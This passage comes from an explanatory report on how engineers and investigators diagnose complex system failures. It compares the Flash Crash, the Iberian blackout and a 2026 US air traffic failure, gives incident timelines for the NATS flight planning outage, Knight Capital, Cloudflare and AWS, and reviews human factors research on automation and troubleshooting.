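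Aldrich and colleagues also compared the crash with 9 August 2011, the day CME handled more messages than ever before. The markets were similarly nervous, and prices followed a similar path over the same hour but did not suddenly collapse and rebound. The comparison suggests that heavy message traffic in a nervous market does not cause a crash by itself. Perrow found that accident investigations lacked this kind of comparison.

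The evidence that Sarao did not cause the crash is still only probabilistic. Some firm's program might have reacted to his orders deep in the order book by withdrawing from the market, which might have prompted others to withdraw. Researchers can't check this because firms keep their trading programs secret, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that such a mechanism "cannot be disproven ex-post". They built a simulation in which the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to traders who care about a company's underlying value, but they say other explanations could also fit.

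They add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, no one, including him, could have foreseen it. Whether he could have foreseen it matters a lot to a court deciding blame, but much less to an engineer, who would want to remove the fault either way.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Grid operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission network shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's 472-page final report in March 2026, nearly eleven months after the blackout. The panel had 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and its chairs came from two operators unaffected by the blackout.

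The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Power plants disconnect, or "trip", to protect themselves when the voltage exceeds a set limit. The panel had already published most of the sequence of events in its first, factual report in October 2025.

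| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:07 and 12:19 to 12:22 | Power and voltage swing back and forth. Operators calm the swings, partly by cutting exports to France, but their measures also raise the voltage in Spain. |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage climbs. Small wind and solar plants producing 208 megawatts (MW) disconnect. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and 355 MW of generation goes with it. |
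| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Solar plants in Badajoz producing 727 MW trip. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, removing another 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid. Automatic systems start cutting off customers to save the network. |
| 12:33:21 | The overhead lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese systems collapse. |

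Some of the plants that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and made more plants trip. The automatic defences made little difference because designers had built them to handle a shortage of power. Cutting off customers helps in a shortage, but it also leaves the lines lightly loaded, which tends to push the voltage up. The collapse came 27 seconds after the Granada trip, too soon for any operator to explain the trips and act.

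ENTSO-E's summary of the final report lists several causes rather than one: the swings, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how plants regulated voltage, sudden cuts in output, generator disconnections, and uneven ability to stabilise the grid. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind, so the panel had no earlier case to compare it with.

The panel acknowledged that it could not explain some generator trips because fault recordings were missing and data were poorly synchronised. A fault recording is a detailed trace of voltage and current that equipment saves when something goes wrong. Without one, investigators may know that a plant disconnected but not what its protective equipment had measured.

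Badly synchronised clocks cause a related problem, because the order of two events can change how investigators should interpret them. If a plant tripped after the voltage passed the limit, its protection worked as intended, but if it tripped while the voltage was still within the limit, it disconnected too early and helped to cause the rise. The Badajoz trips and the next group were only about half a second apart, so a clock that was wrong by one second could reverse their recorded order.

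The panel could still explain the blackout as a whole despite the gaps. A grid obeys known physical laws, so engineers can calculate how losing a given plant would affect the voltage and check the result against the surviving recordings. The chain of rising voltage and tripping plants is well supported, even though the reasons for some of the trips are missing.

People disagree more about who was responsible than about this chain of events. The Spanish government's investigation, which reported in June 2025, found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled only ten conventional plants for that purpose, and some of them had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Red Eléctrica blamed the plants, and the electricity companies blamed Red Eléctrica's planning.

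Both could be right, since one more plant on duty might have prevented the blackout, and so might better performance from the plants already running. Choosing between them means deciding whose job it was to keep the voltage down, which a better recording would not settle. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this judgement when they define a fault as an "adjudged" cause.

### The American air traffic failure of 13 November 2026

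On Friday 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, held flights on the ground across the country. Radio and radar links had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the trouble spread at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and traffic did not resume until 8:15. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the ground stop had not directly caused all of them.

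The network became stable again after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked traffic from a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. A technician at El Dorado was installing a new router, a device that directs data through a network. Blocking both sites was a sensible way to limit the disruption, but nobody could tell from the recovery whether the trouble came from El Dorado, Amarillo or the two together.

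The official explanation changed several times over the next eighteen days. On 14 November Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the cause was either an error by the contractor or a faulty piece of equipment. On 15 November the FAA said a surge of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed its ageing equipment, but it did not explain why the surge had started.

According to Burke (2026), in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, Duffy said the following day that the newer routers had kept working but old devices made by Cisco had been unable to cope with the flood. L3Harris took one of the old devices to its laboratory in Florida.

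The new device came from Juniper, a manufacturer owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Investigators wanted to know why it had behaved differently from the devices installed in 68 earlier projects. Funk (2026) reported on 18 November, in *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*, that they were still trying to determine whether a technician had misconfigured it or the device itself was faulty.

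HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, rejected the second possibility in an interview with Burke (2026), *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked 'As Configured'*. He said the device was a simple bridge between old and new kinds of circuit, not a router. It had worked as configured, he said, but the configuration included a feature the job did not require, multicasting, which sends the same data to many recipients at once.

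On 30 November L3Harris announced that its investigation had found an incompatibility between two types of router. It said that a recent switch from copper wire to optical fibre had made the problem worse, resulting in a flood of messages. L3Harris had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, but didn't name the manufacturer. HPE said that L3Harris had not asked it for the change, and Cisco did not comment.

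CNN's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026) noted that the FAA had not independently confirmed this finding. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, testified to Congress the next day, and his account only partly matched the finding. Technicians had first tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, it still could not configure itself properly because of a flaw in the fibre line. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), a technician forced the installation through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line and then flooded the network.

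Bedford blamed a bad installation and a bad configuration. He also spoke of a design flaw that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time" (quoted in Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (ABC News, 2026) described the installation as the "preliminary root cause". On 2 December, Duffy told senators that a configuration error and inadequate monitoring had contributed.

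The FAA has confirmed part of the contractor's finding. Both describe a flood of messages that arose from several conditions together during a move from copper to fibre. But L3Harris emphasised incompatible equipment, whereas Bedford focused on how L3Harris had done the work. As of 2 December, the FAA had not publicly adopted the conclusion that the equipment was incompatible.

In its explanation, each company also places most of the fault outside its own work. The explanations could still fit together. L3Harris, HPE and the FAA would each be partly right if a device with an unneeded feature switched on had been installed on a flawed line beside an older type of router that could not handle its messages. Outsiders can't check this without the configuration files and test results.

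Amarillo is a problem for all of these accounts. The router there had been installed a few weeks earlier and also malfunctioned, according to MPR News. If it contributed, a flawed line and a forced installation in Arkansas can't be the only causes. Hanson points out that L3Harris mentioned neither site and did not say why the flood had reached centres across the country.

Controllers reported trouble on their backup lines as well as their primary ones, and in Bedford's account the cascade began on a backup line. This looks like a common-mode failure, since the backup lines were exposed to the same flood as the primary ones.

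Investigators of the 2026 failure had an earlier case to guide them. In 2009, an outage delayed 820 flights, and the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became L3Harris. A precedent like this helps investigators decide where to look first, but it can also lead them to settle too early on a familiar explanation. If Bedford is right about the design flaw, a technician's mistake is not enough to explain the 2026 failure.

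### Comparing the three investigations

| | Flash Crash | Iberian blackout | Air traffic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of failure | Four and a half minutes of falling prices | 27 seconds from the first large trip to collapse, then up to about 16 hours to restore the grid | Nearly five hours |
| Time to the main explanation | Nearly five months | Nearly eleven months | 17 days for the contractor, 18 for the FAA's preliminary account |
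| Evidence | Orders and trades timed to the millisecond | Recordings from the grid and its plants, some missing or badly synchronised | Traffic rates, the devices themselves and the history of the installation |
| Established | The order of prices and trades, and the size and rule of the large sale | Rising voltage and generator trips reinforced each other | A flood of messages destabilised the network |
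| Unknown or disputed | Sarao's influence, and whether the pause ended the crash | Why some generators tripped, and who should have prevented the blackout | How the conditions combined, and the role of Amarillo |

The blackout had the fastest collapse of the three cases and took the longest to explain. The air traffic failure went on for hours, and the FAA gave an official explanation in under three weeks, though it is the least complete of the three. Three cases are far too few to establish a rule, but they fit the earlier argument that speed hurts diagnosis mainly while a failure is happening. The length of the later investigation seems to depend less on speed than on how many organisations hold the evidence and how much proof the investigators demand.

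Better records did not always lead to more agreement about causes. The Flash Crash has by far the most detailed timeline, but its causes were still in dispute six years later. An order book shows each order but not the reason for it. To know what other traders would have done if Sarao had not traded, researchers would need the rules inside hundreds of private programs, and would need to know why people switched some of them off. The blackout's investigators had worse records but could use physics to fill some of the gaps.

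### Why investigators cannot rerun the failure

A rerun would settle many of these disputes, but it would have to start from the same state as the original. Rerunning the Flash Crash would require every trader's holdings, every program's settings and the same nervousness among traders that afternoon. Nobody recorded all of that, and firms have since changed their programs because of the crash. To rerun the blackout, engineers would need the same weather, demand and plants in operation, and they would risk cutting power to two countries again.

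Investigators can sometimes reproduce part of a failure. Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that by 17 November, four days after the failure, investigators had recreated what happened at El Dorado, but Duffy said the underlying cause was still unclear. Reproducing a failure shows that the conditions in the test are sufficient for it, but not which of them are necessary.

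To find that out, engineers have to vary the conditions. Bedford's three elements, each either present or absent, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and a laboratory with the right equipment could test them all. Ten suspected conditions would give 1,024. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that any of millions of actions in the markets that day might have triggered the fall in prices, so nobody could test every combination, even with a perfect copy of the market.

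Testing combinations of conditions matters because removing one condition at a time can mislead. If two traders each place a sale large enough to crash a fragile market, the market still crashes when either sale is removed. Neither sale passes the but-for test, although together they explain the crash. An investigator would discover this only by removing both.

Investigators can use simulations and comparison cases in place of a rerun. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, and several sets of assumptions may produce the same crash. Comparison cases are real, but they differ from the failure in many ways at once. The 68 installations that caused no trouble suggest that the new type of device was not enough by itself to flood the network. But investigators can't tell from them which difference mattered at El Dorado, because the line, the technician's settings and the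 neighbouring equipment may all have been different.

Organisations can act before they have proof of the cause. By 18 November, almost two weeks before L3Harris announced its finding, the FAA had paused further installations and switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other Juniper devices. These precautions were less disruptive than another ground stop would have been. But if the real fault lies in the older routers, as L3Harris's request for new software may imply, the precautions have not removed it, and another device could trigger it by sending the routers too many messages.

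## Diagnosing a failure while it is still causing harm

Unlike official investigators, responders have to look for the cause while the harm continues, and testing an explanation takes time they could otherwise spend limiting the damage. A few organisations have published detailed timelines of this work, which record what responders believed at each stage as well as what turned out to be true.

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation, a single flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for most of the United Kingdom's airspace. The effort to diagnose this failure is among those documented in the most detail. NATS, the company that runs air traffic control there, investigated its own response, and an independent panel then examined it in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight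 Planning System Failure* (2024).

### How two places called DVL stopped the system

Before a flight, an airline files a plan that lists points along the route, called waypoints. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, adds more waypoints and sends both the airline's route and its own longer list to the countries concerned. At NATS, a program called FPRSA-R then picks out the part of the route that lies in UK airspace, so that controllers can see it on their screens.

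At 8:32 a.m. the program received the plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It searched Eurocontrol's list and correctly found APSOV and SITET, the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It then looked for the same two points in the airline's route to find the stretch between them.

| Waypoint, in order of flight | Location | In Eurocontrol's list | In the airline's route |
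|---|---|---|---|
| DVL | Devil's Lake, North Dakota | Yes | Yes |
| APSOV | Entry to UK airspace | Yes | Yes |
| SITET | Exit from UK airspace | Yes | No |
| ETRAT | Just beyond the exit | Yes | No |
| DVL | Deauville, France | Yes | No |
| LGL | France | Yes | Yes |

APSOV was in the airline's route but SITET wasn't, which the rules allow. The program therefore tried the next point on Eurocontrol's list, ETRAT, which was also missing, and then DVL, the code for Deauville. It found DVL in the airline's route, but there that code referred to Devil's Lake, about 4,000 nautical miles away. The aircraft was due to pass Devil's Lake nearly six hours before it reached the UK.

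The program now had a UK crossing that ended before it began. It raised an error of last resort and shut itself down, as designed, to avoid giving controllers false information. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. All of this took less than 20 seconds. The two systems had separate hardware, power supplies and data feeds but ran the same software, so this was a common-mode failure.

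If Deauville's code had been different, the search would have moved on to LGL, which was in both lists, and the plan would probably have gone through unnoticed. NATS identified six conditions that all had to hold for the failure to occur. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans in five years without that combination occurring.

The fault was a missing check that would have ignored any waypoint before the entry point. NATS's design guide had described the check, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, accidentally left it out of the code.

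This explanation was incomplete. In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the original 2018 version of the system in a simulator and gave it the same flight plan, and the program kept running. A separate test in the 2018 code detected that the route made no sense and set the plan aside for a person to handle. Comsoft had dropped that test when it rewrote the code in 2021, and NATS did not know the test had ever existed until this rerun.

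The Civil Aviation Authority's panel thought the system should have set the plan aside and carried on with the others. NATS had told the panel that this was impossible because the error stopped the software before it could remove the plan, and that the software couldn't determine whether the error affected one plan or many. But the 2018 version did set the plan aside in the rerun, so the panel's suggestion was evidently practical. Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the backup should never have received a plan that had just shut down the primary system.

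### Why restarting made no difference

The engineers on site received an alarm immediately. The program's log showed when the program had shut down, but not which flight plan was responsible. The engineers checked the system and tried restarting it.

Restarting the program couldn't clear this fault, because the same plan was still waiting to be processed and would shut the program down every time. Restarting does clear many faults that depend on rare timing.

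Flight plans reach FPRSA-R through a message switch called AMS-UK, which keeps each message in a "pending" queue until FPRSA-R acknowledges it. FPRSA-R had shut down before it could acknowledge the French Bee plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time the engineers restarted FPRSA-R and it reconnected, AMS-UK sent the plan again and FPRSA-R shut down again. AMS-UK had no function to stop resending a message after repeated failures.

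An operator followed the standard procedure and set up a "pause" queue to hold messages back. But this queue caught only new messages, and the French Bee plan was already in the pending queue.

The staff now wrongly believed that AMS-UK was sending nothing to FPRSA-R. According to NATS, they therefore ruled out a single flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complex fault inside FPRSA-R. The inference was reasonable, since a program that keeps failing without any input probably has something wrong with it. The failed restarts could not reveal the mistake, because a broken program and a healthy one that keeps receiving a fatal message look the same from outside. As with the scanner in the coffee example, the responders needed one more piece of information, the contents of the pending queue.

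### Four levels of engineer

NATS has four levels of technical support. Level 1 engineers are always on site, and each is competent on 50 to 60 systems. Level 2 engineers each know roughly five systems well, but on a public holiday they are on call at home. Level 3 engineers are the company's experts on particular systems and normally work office hours. Level 4 is the manufacturer.

The Level 1 team tried restarting the software at 8:59 a.m. and phoned the Level 2 engineer at 9:06. The engineer guided them remotely for about an hour. By 10:12 they had run out of remote options, so the engineer set off for the control centre at Swanwick to switch the hardware off and on again, which the Level 1 team could not do on their own. Traffic was heavy, and the engineer arrived at 11:47.

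At 10:58 the incident team discussed calling a Level 3 engineer, but nobody did so until 11:53. Meanwhile, the Level 2 engineer led several full restarts, which all failed. At 12:26 the team requested more detailed logs. The Level 3 engineer found an unfamiliar message in them and called Comsoft at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure began.

Comsoft had built both AMS-UK and FPRSA-R. Its engineers saw from the logs that FPRSA-R was receiving one message repeatedly. In a second call at 12:51, they asked how AMS-UK was set up and found pending messages that nobody at NATS had known about. At 12:58 they told the operator to move those messages to a separate queue, which isolated the one causing the failure and let the rest through.

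At that point the responders had diagnosed enough to mitigate the failure, but nobody knew until later why the message was fatal. NATS put the time from contacting Comsoft to having a plan at 20 minutes, while Comsoft's estimate was within 30 minutes.

NATS might have had the answer sooner if it had called earlier. It calculated that without the Level 2 engineer's 95-minute drive, and with everything else at the same pace, the likely solution would have come at 11:23. That would still have been too late to avoid the flight restrictions NATS announced at 10:45.

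But this calculation assumes that NATS would still have called each level of support only after the previous one had run out of ideas. If somebody had telephoned Comsoft at 10:12, when the remote attempts ended, and the diagnosis had taken the same 19 minutes, the answer would have come at 10:31, before the announcement. This is optimistic, because nobody had yet obtained the detailed logs, and Comsoft told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that NATS's earlier work had helped it eliminate several causes quickly. Still, NATS concluded that earlier contact would most likely have shortened the failure.

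Restoring the service took more time after the message was found. FPRSA-R was ready 26 minutes after AMS-UK, partly because of a password problem. Only one of the two FPRSA-R servers held the password database, and the engineers had started the other one first, so it rejected the Level 2 engineer's correct password. NATS then tested the system before using it for live traffic. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m., and NATS lifted the last flight restrictions at 6:03 p.m.

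### Entering flight plans by hand

While the engineers searched for the cause, other staff typed flight plans into the system that feeds the controllers' screens. They could enter about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that FPRSA-R typically processes at busy times. Swanwick had seven terminals for this work. All incoming plans came out of one printer, in a format that staff had to translate before typing. The control centre at Prestwick in Scotland had two more terminals, but its staff had no training in entering complete plans.

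NATS also had a reserve, because the system behind the controllers' screens stores the next four hours of flight data. But the stored data goes out of date as flights change their routes and times, and staff had to type in the changes. NATS told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that it would need to restrict traffic after about two hours, however much data it stored. Some of the people responding to the failure had thought they had nearly four hours.

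The first restrictions began at 11 a.m. and limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour. The limit fell to 60 at 12:30 p.m. and to 30 at 1 p.m., although NATS exempted some flights.

The manual work kept flights safe, and NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure. But about 2,000 fewer flights operated than NATS had forecast. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

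A little extra help would not let people keep up with such a system. After the repair, FPRSA-R processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes. Staff typing in 60 plans an hour would need 50 hours to enter the same 3,000 plans (four hours at 750 an hour).

The panel asked NATS what it would need to increase its manual capacity. NATS estimated that reaching 80 per cent of FPRSA-R's capacity would take about 200 more staff, working around the clock through the busiest seven months of the year, and would cost £10.75 million a year. It also said that so much typing would introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel accepted that this expansion was not justified, but asked NATS to look for cheaper improvements.

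Having more engineers on site might shorten a long failure, whereas more typists would keep more aircraft flying while it lasted. NATS also estimated that keeping Level 2 engineers at both control centres at all times would take another 102 engineers and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The panel thought there was a case for doing it only in busy periods.

### Knight Capital: undoing the wrong change

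NATS had about two hours before it had to restrict flights. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no comparable time in reserve when its trading system failed on 1 August 2012.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began when a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with this flag activated the old function when they reached the eighth server.

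Power Peg broke each customer order into smaller ones and originally stopped once those had filled it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop, without retesting Power Peg. During the failure, the server therefore kept sending orders regardless of how much had already been bought or sold. It produced more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

Knight lost more than $460 million on the shares it had accidentally traded. Spread over 45 minutes, that is about $10 million a minute.

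While trying to stop the orders, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. It is unclear how much of the loss came from this mistake.

Knight's return to the previous version was an understandable mistake. When a system fails just after a change, it is reasonable to suspect the change, and undoing it, as Mace recommends, usually works because the previous version was sound. But Knight's previous version contained the fault, and the incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it.

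The company's email already contained information that might have led the technicians to the right server. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated messages with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the failure after the market opened.

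Senior staff saw a huge position building up when the market opened. But the position was in an account that held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their risk-monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the servers from the market without knowing about Power Peg. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it behaved abnormally, and no automatic block on further orders once the firm's total exposure reached a set limit. The technicians were therefore trying to diagnose and repair the system while it continued to trade.

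### Cloudflare: a failure that came and went

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out malicious visitors. On 18 November 2025, many of those sites began showing error pages. Cloudflare (2025) described how its engineers misread the symptoms.

At 11:05 a.m. UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on one of its databases. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, which went into a file the company uses to distinguish people from bots. The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, and the software that read it had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. According to Cloudflare's timeline, the first errors reached customers at 11:28.

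Engineers were introducing the change gradually across a group of database servers. Every five minutes, the query ran on one part of the group and sent out a new file, which was bad if that part already had the change and good otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error.

Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. The company had recently faced a series of very large attacks, in which many computers flood a network with traffic. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down. The company hosts that page entirely outside its own network, so some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the page.

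*Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, a post on a blog about software failures, points out that an intermittent problem is generally much harder to diagnose than a stable one. This is partly because it makes tests unreliable. Suppose half the database servers have the change, so each new file has an even chance of being good. A useless remedy tried during a bad spell then has a 50 per cent chance of appearing to work when the next file arrives, and a 25 per cent chance of appearing to work for two files in a row. Cloudflare's engineers tried redirecting and limiting traffic while the failure was intermittent. Eventually every database server had the change and the failure became constant, which was worse for customers but presumably easier to diagnose.

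Different versions of Cloudflare's software also produced different symptoms. The newer one returned error pages, while the older one kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that used the score to block bots could therefore turn away real people. Cloudflare's debugging tools slowed the network further, because they automatically attached extra information to each error, and with so many errors this used a lot of processing power.

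The engineers reduced the harm before they knew the cause. At 1:05 p.m. they made two services bypass the newer software, which helped even though the older version had the problem too. By 1:37 p.m. they were confident that the file was the cause. They distributed an earlier copy, and most traffic was flowing normally by 2:30 p.m.

Full recovery took until 5:06 p.m. Engineers had to restart services that the failure had left in a bad state. A backlog of login attempts, made worse by retries, also overloaded the company's control panel for almost an hour after the main repair.

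### Amazon Web Services: a long recovery after a quick repair

The Amazon Web Services failure a month earlier had a much longer gap between repair and recovery. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a race condition deleted the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services use. Computers use DNS to look up the network address for a name, so programs could no longer find the database.

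Engineers had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the trouble began. They must have found the missing records by then, whether or not they knew why the records had disappeared. But Amazon did not declare all its services restored until 3:01 p.m., more than twelve and a half hours later.

The blog that published *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* quotes Amazon's explanation of the delay. One of the systems behind Amazon's rented servers needed repair, and Amazon had no established procedure for that situation, so engineers had to improvise. They worked carefully to avoid causing further damage.

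An automatic safeguard caused another problem. Amazon's load balancers spread incoming traffic across many servers and regularly check each server's health. During the recovery, new servers went into service before information about their network connections had reached the rest of the system. Healthy servers therefore failed their checks, and the load balancers removed them, then restored them when the next check succeeded.

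This switching back and forth added load to the checking system and slowed it. The delays triggered automatic "failovers", which took more servers out of use. As with metastable failures, removing the original trigger had not stopped the failure. At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled the automatic failovers, which returned the healthy servers to service and ended the connection errors.

The engineers could make this repair because Amazon had given them a way to switch the safeguard off. They also had to make a second diagnosis, more than seven hours after the database records were restored, by recognising that the checks were wrong and the servers were healthy.

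### Where the time went

The four timelines are roughly comparable if each one starts when the harm began.

| | Detection | Diagnosis | Mitigation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK flight planning, 2023 | Immediate | 4 h 26 min to find and isolate the message; full mechanism later | 2 h 28 min, when flight restrictions began | 5 h 55 min for automatic processing; 9 h 31 min for all restrictions to end |
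| Knight Capital, 2012 | At the market open | Wrong at first; time of correct diagnosis unclear | About 45 min, when the orders stopped | The $460 million loss was permanent |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | 3 min | 2 h 9 min | 1 h 37 min in part; 3 h 2 min for most traffic | 5 h 38 min |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Unclear | Under 3 h for the missing records | Under 3 h for the records; about 10 h for the failovers | About 15 h |

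In every case where the time of detection is known, people saw quickly that something was wrong, even at Knight, where they had missed the earlier warnings. The main delays came afterwards, and the reasons for them differed.

In the UK timeline, the responders took 4 hours and 26 minutes to isolate the message. They spent the first 100 minutes on restarts, checks and remote support. The Level 2 engineer's drive took another 95 minutes, and the call to Comsoft came 52 minutes after the engineer arrived. The work with Comsoft took the remaining 19 minutes.

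The drive was a staffing delay, and the later password problem was an access delay. NATS also caused the slow escalation from one level of engineer to the next. It had no rule about when to call the manufacturer, no single document listing its suppliers' contact details, and no one person in charge of the whole incident. The incident team heard suggestions to call for more help but stayed focused on solving the problem.

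The system's own behaviour also delayed the diagnosis. Its log did not show which message had caused the failure, both copies of the system failed in the same way, and the problem arose from how two separate systems worked together. Comsoft told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that NATS's engineers could not reasonably have been expected to find the cause without its help.

Better documentation might have made the problem easier to diagnose, though. The people who had built the pending queue understood how it behaved. NATS admitted that its engineers lacked diagrams showing how its systems connected, but classed this as a minor finding and called it "effectively impossible" to keep a complete map up to date. The panel thought the finding was major, and its view is more convincing because a false belief about one of those connections had sent the engineers looking in the wrong place.

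Staffing explains little of the delay at Cloudflare. An automated test detected the problem within three minutes, and engineers were on a call four minutes later. The alternating files and the coincidence with the status page misled engineers who were already working on the problem. A clearer error message might still have helped, since the software reported that an error had crashed it but didn't name the oversized file.

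Amazon's lack of a recovery procedure could count as a documentation problem, but nobody can write detailed instructions for a failure that nobody has foreseen. More general controls, such as the switch for disabling failovers, are easier to prepare in advance.

Knight's delays were mostly organisational. The firm had warnings that nobody read, no second person to check the installation and no procedure for stopping. Better organisation could have shortened the search for the cause, but Knight would still have lost about $190 million if it had kept trading during a diagnosis as quick as Comsoft's 19 minutes.

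## Experiments and field studies of human troubleshooting

A timeline of one incident shows where the responders went wrong, but not whether other people would have done better. Experimenters can test this by changing one thing about how people work. Much of their research on automation tests an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. Operators keep the tasks the designers couldn't automate, whether or not people are good at them, and also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

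Automation also takes away the practice that operators need. Bainbridge separates the manual skill of steadying a plant from the cognitive skill of diagnosing its faults, but losing the manual skill makes diagnosis harder too. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions. An operator who is out of practice overshoots and corrects repeatedly, and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control.

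Diagnosis also requires a current picture of the plant's state and knowledge of how the plant behaves. People remember that knowledge by using it. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build up a picture of the plant's state. Someone who has to take over suddenly in an emergency has no time for that.

Monitoring an automated plant is a poor substitute for running it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. If a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, nobody can check each decision as it happens.

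She also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on staff who had once run plants by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

Bainbridge did not think training could solve every version of the problem. She argued that if a failure does its damage within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and that if nobody can provide such a response and the possible harm is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she thought the most successful automation might require the most spending on training, because its operators would get the least practice. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems people use them to solve.

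### Noticing a fault

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested whether people are worse at noticing faults when they only watch a system than when they control it. Their 18 participants either steered a marker after a moving target on a screen or watched the system do it. Occasionally the system began to respond differently to the controls, and participants had to report the change. They noticed it faster and more accurately when steering.

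Some participants then switched roles. Practice at steering helped people notice changes when they later only watched, but practice at watching did not help them when they steered. This supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators, although following a target on a screen is far simpler than running a plant.

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry that found the opposite result with professional pilots. Fifteen pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no view of the runway. They took longer to notice a failure when they were steering by hand in the affected direction, and missed failures only then.

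William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling a system helps people notice faults if it gives them useful clues and leaves them enough attention to use those clues. A blind landing leaves little attention to spare. This is plausible, but workload can't be the whole explanation. In a later experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, described by Gawron, participants did two other tasks by hand while they looked after an engine. They detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they ran the engine task themselves and less than 40 per cent when they watched automation run it. In another experiment, people caught fewer of the automation's failures the more reliable it was.

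The kind of failure also affects whether people notice it. In 1968, Vreuls and colleagues had pilots monitor a simulated autopilot during landing. The pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot simply stopped steering, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered off course. A warning light reduced the number they missed. Designers can therefore do a lot to help people notice failures by adding alarms, as the quick detection at NATS and Cloudflare also suggests. But people still have to find out why something failed if the alarm indicates only that it has.

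### Taking over from automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make or recommend decisions. When the program failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control over the decisions had a better grasp. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason for the poorer grasp was that automation had people receiving answers instead of working them out.

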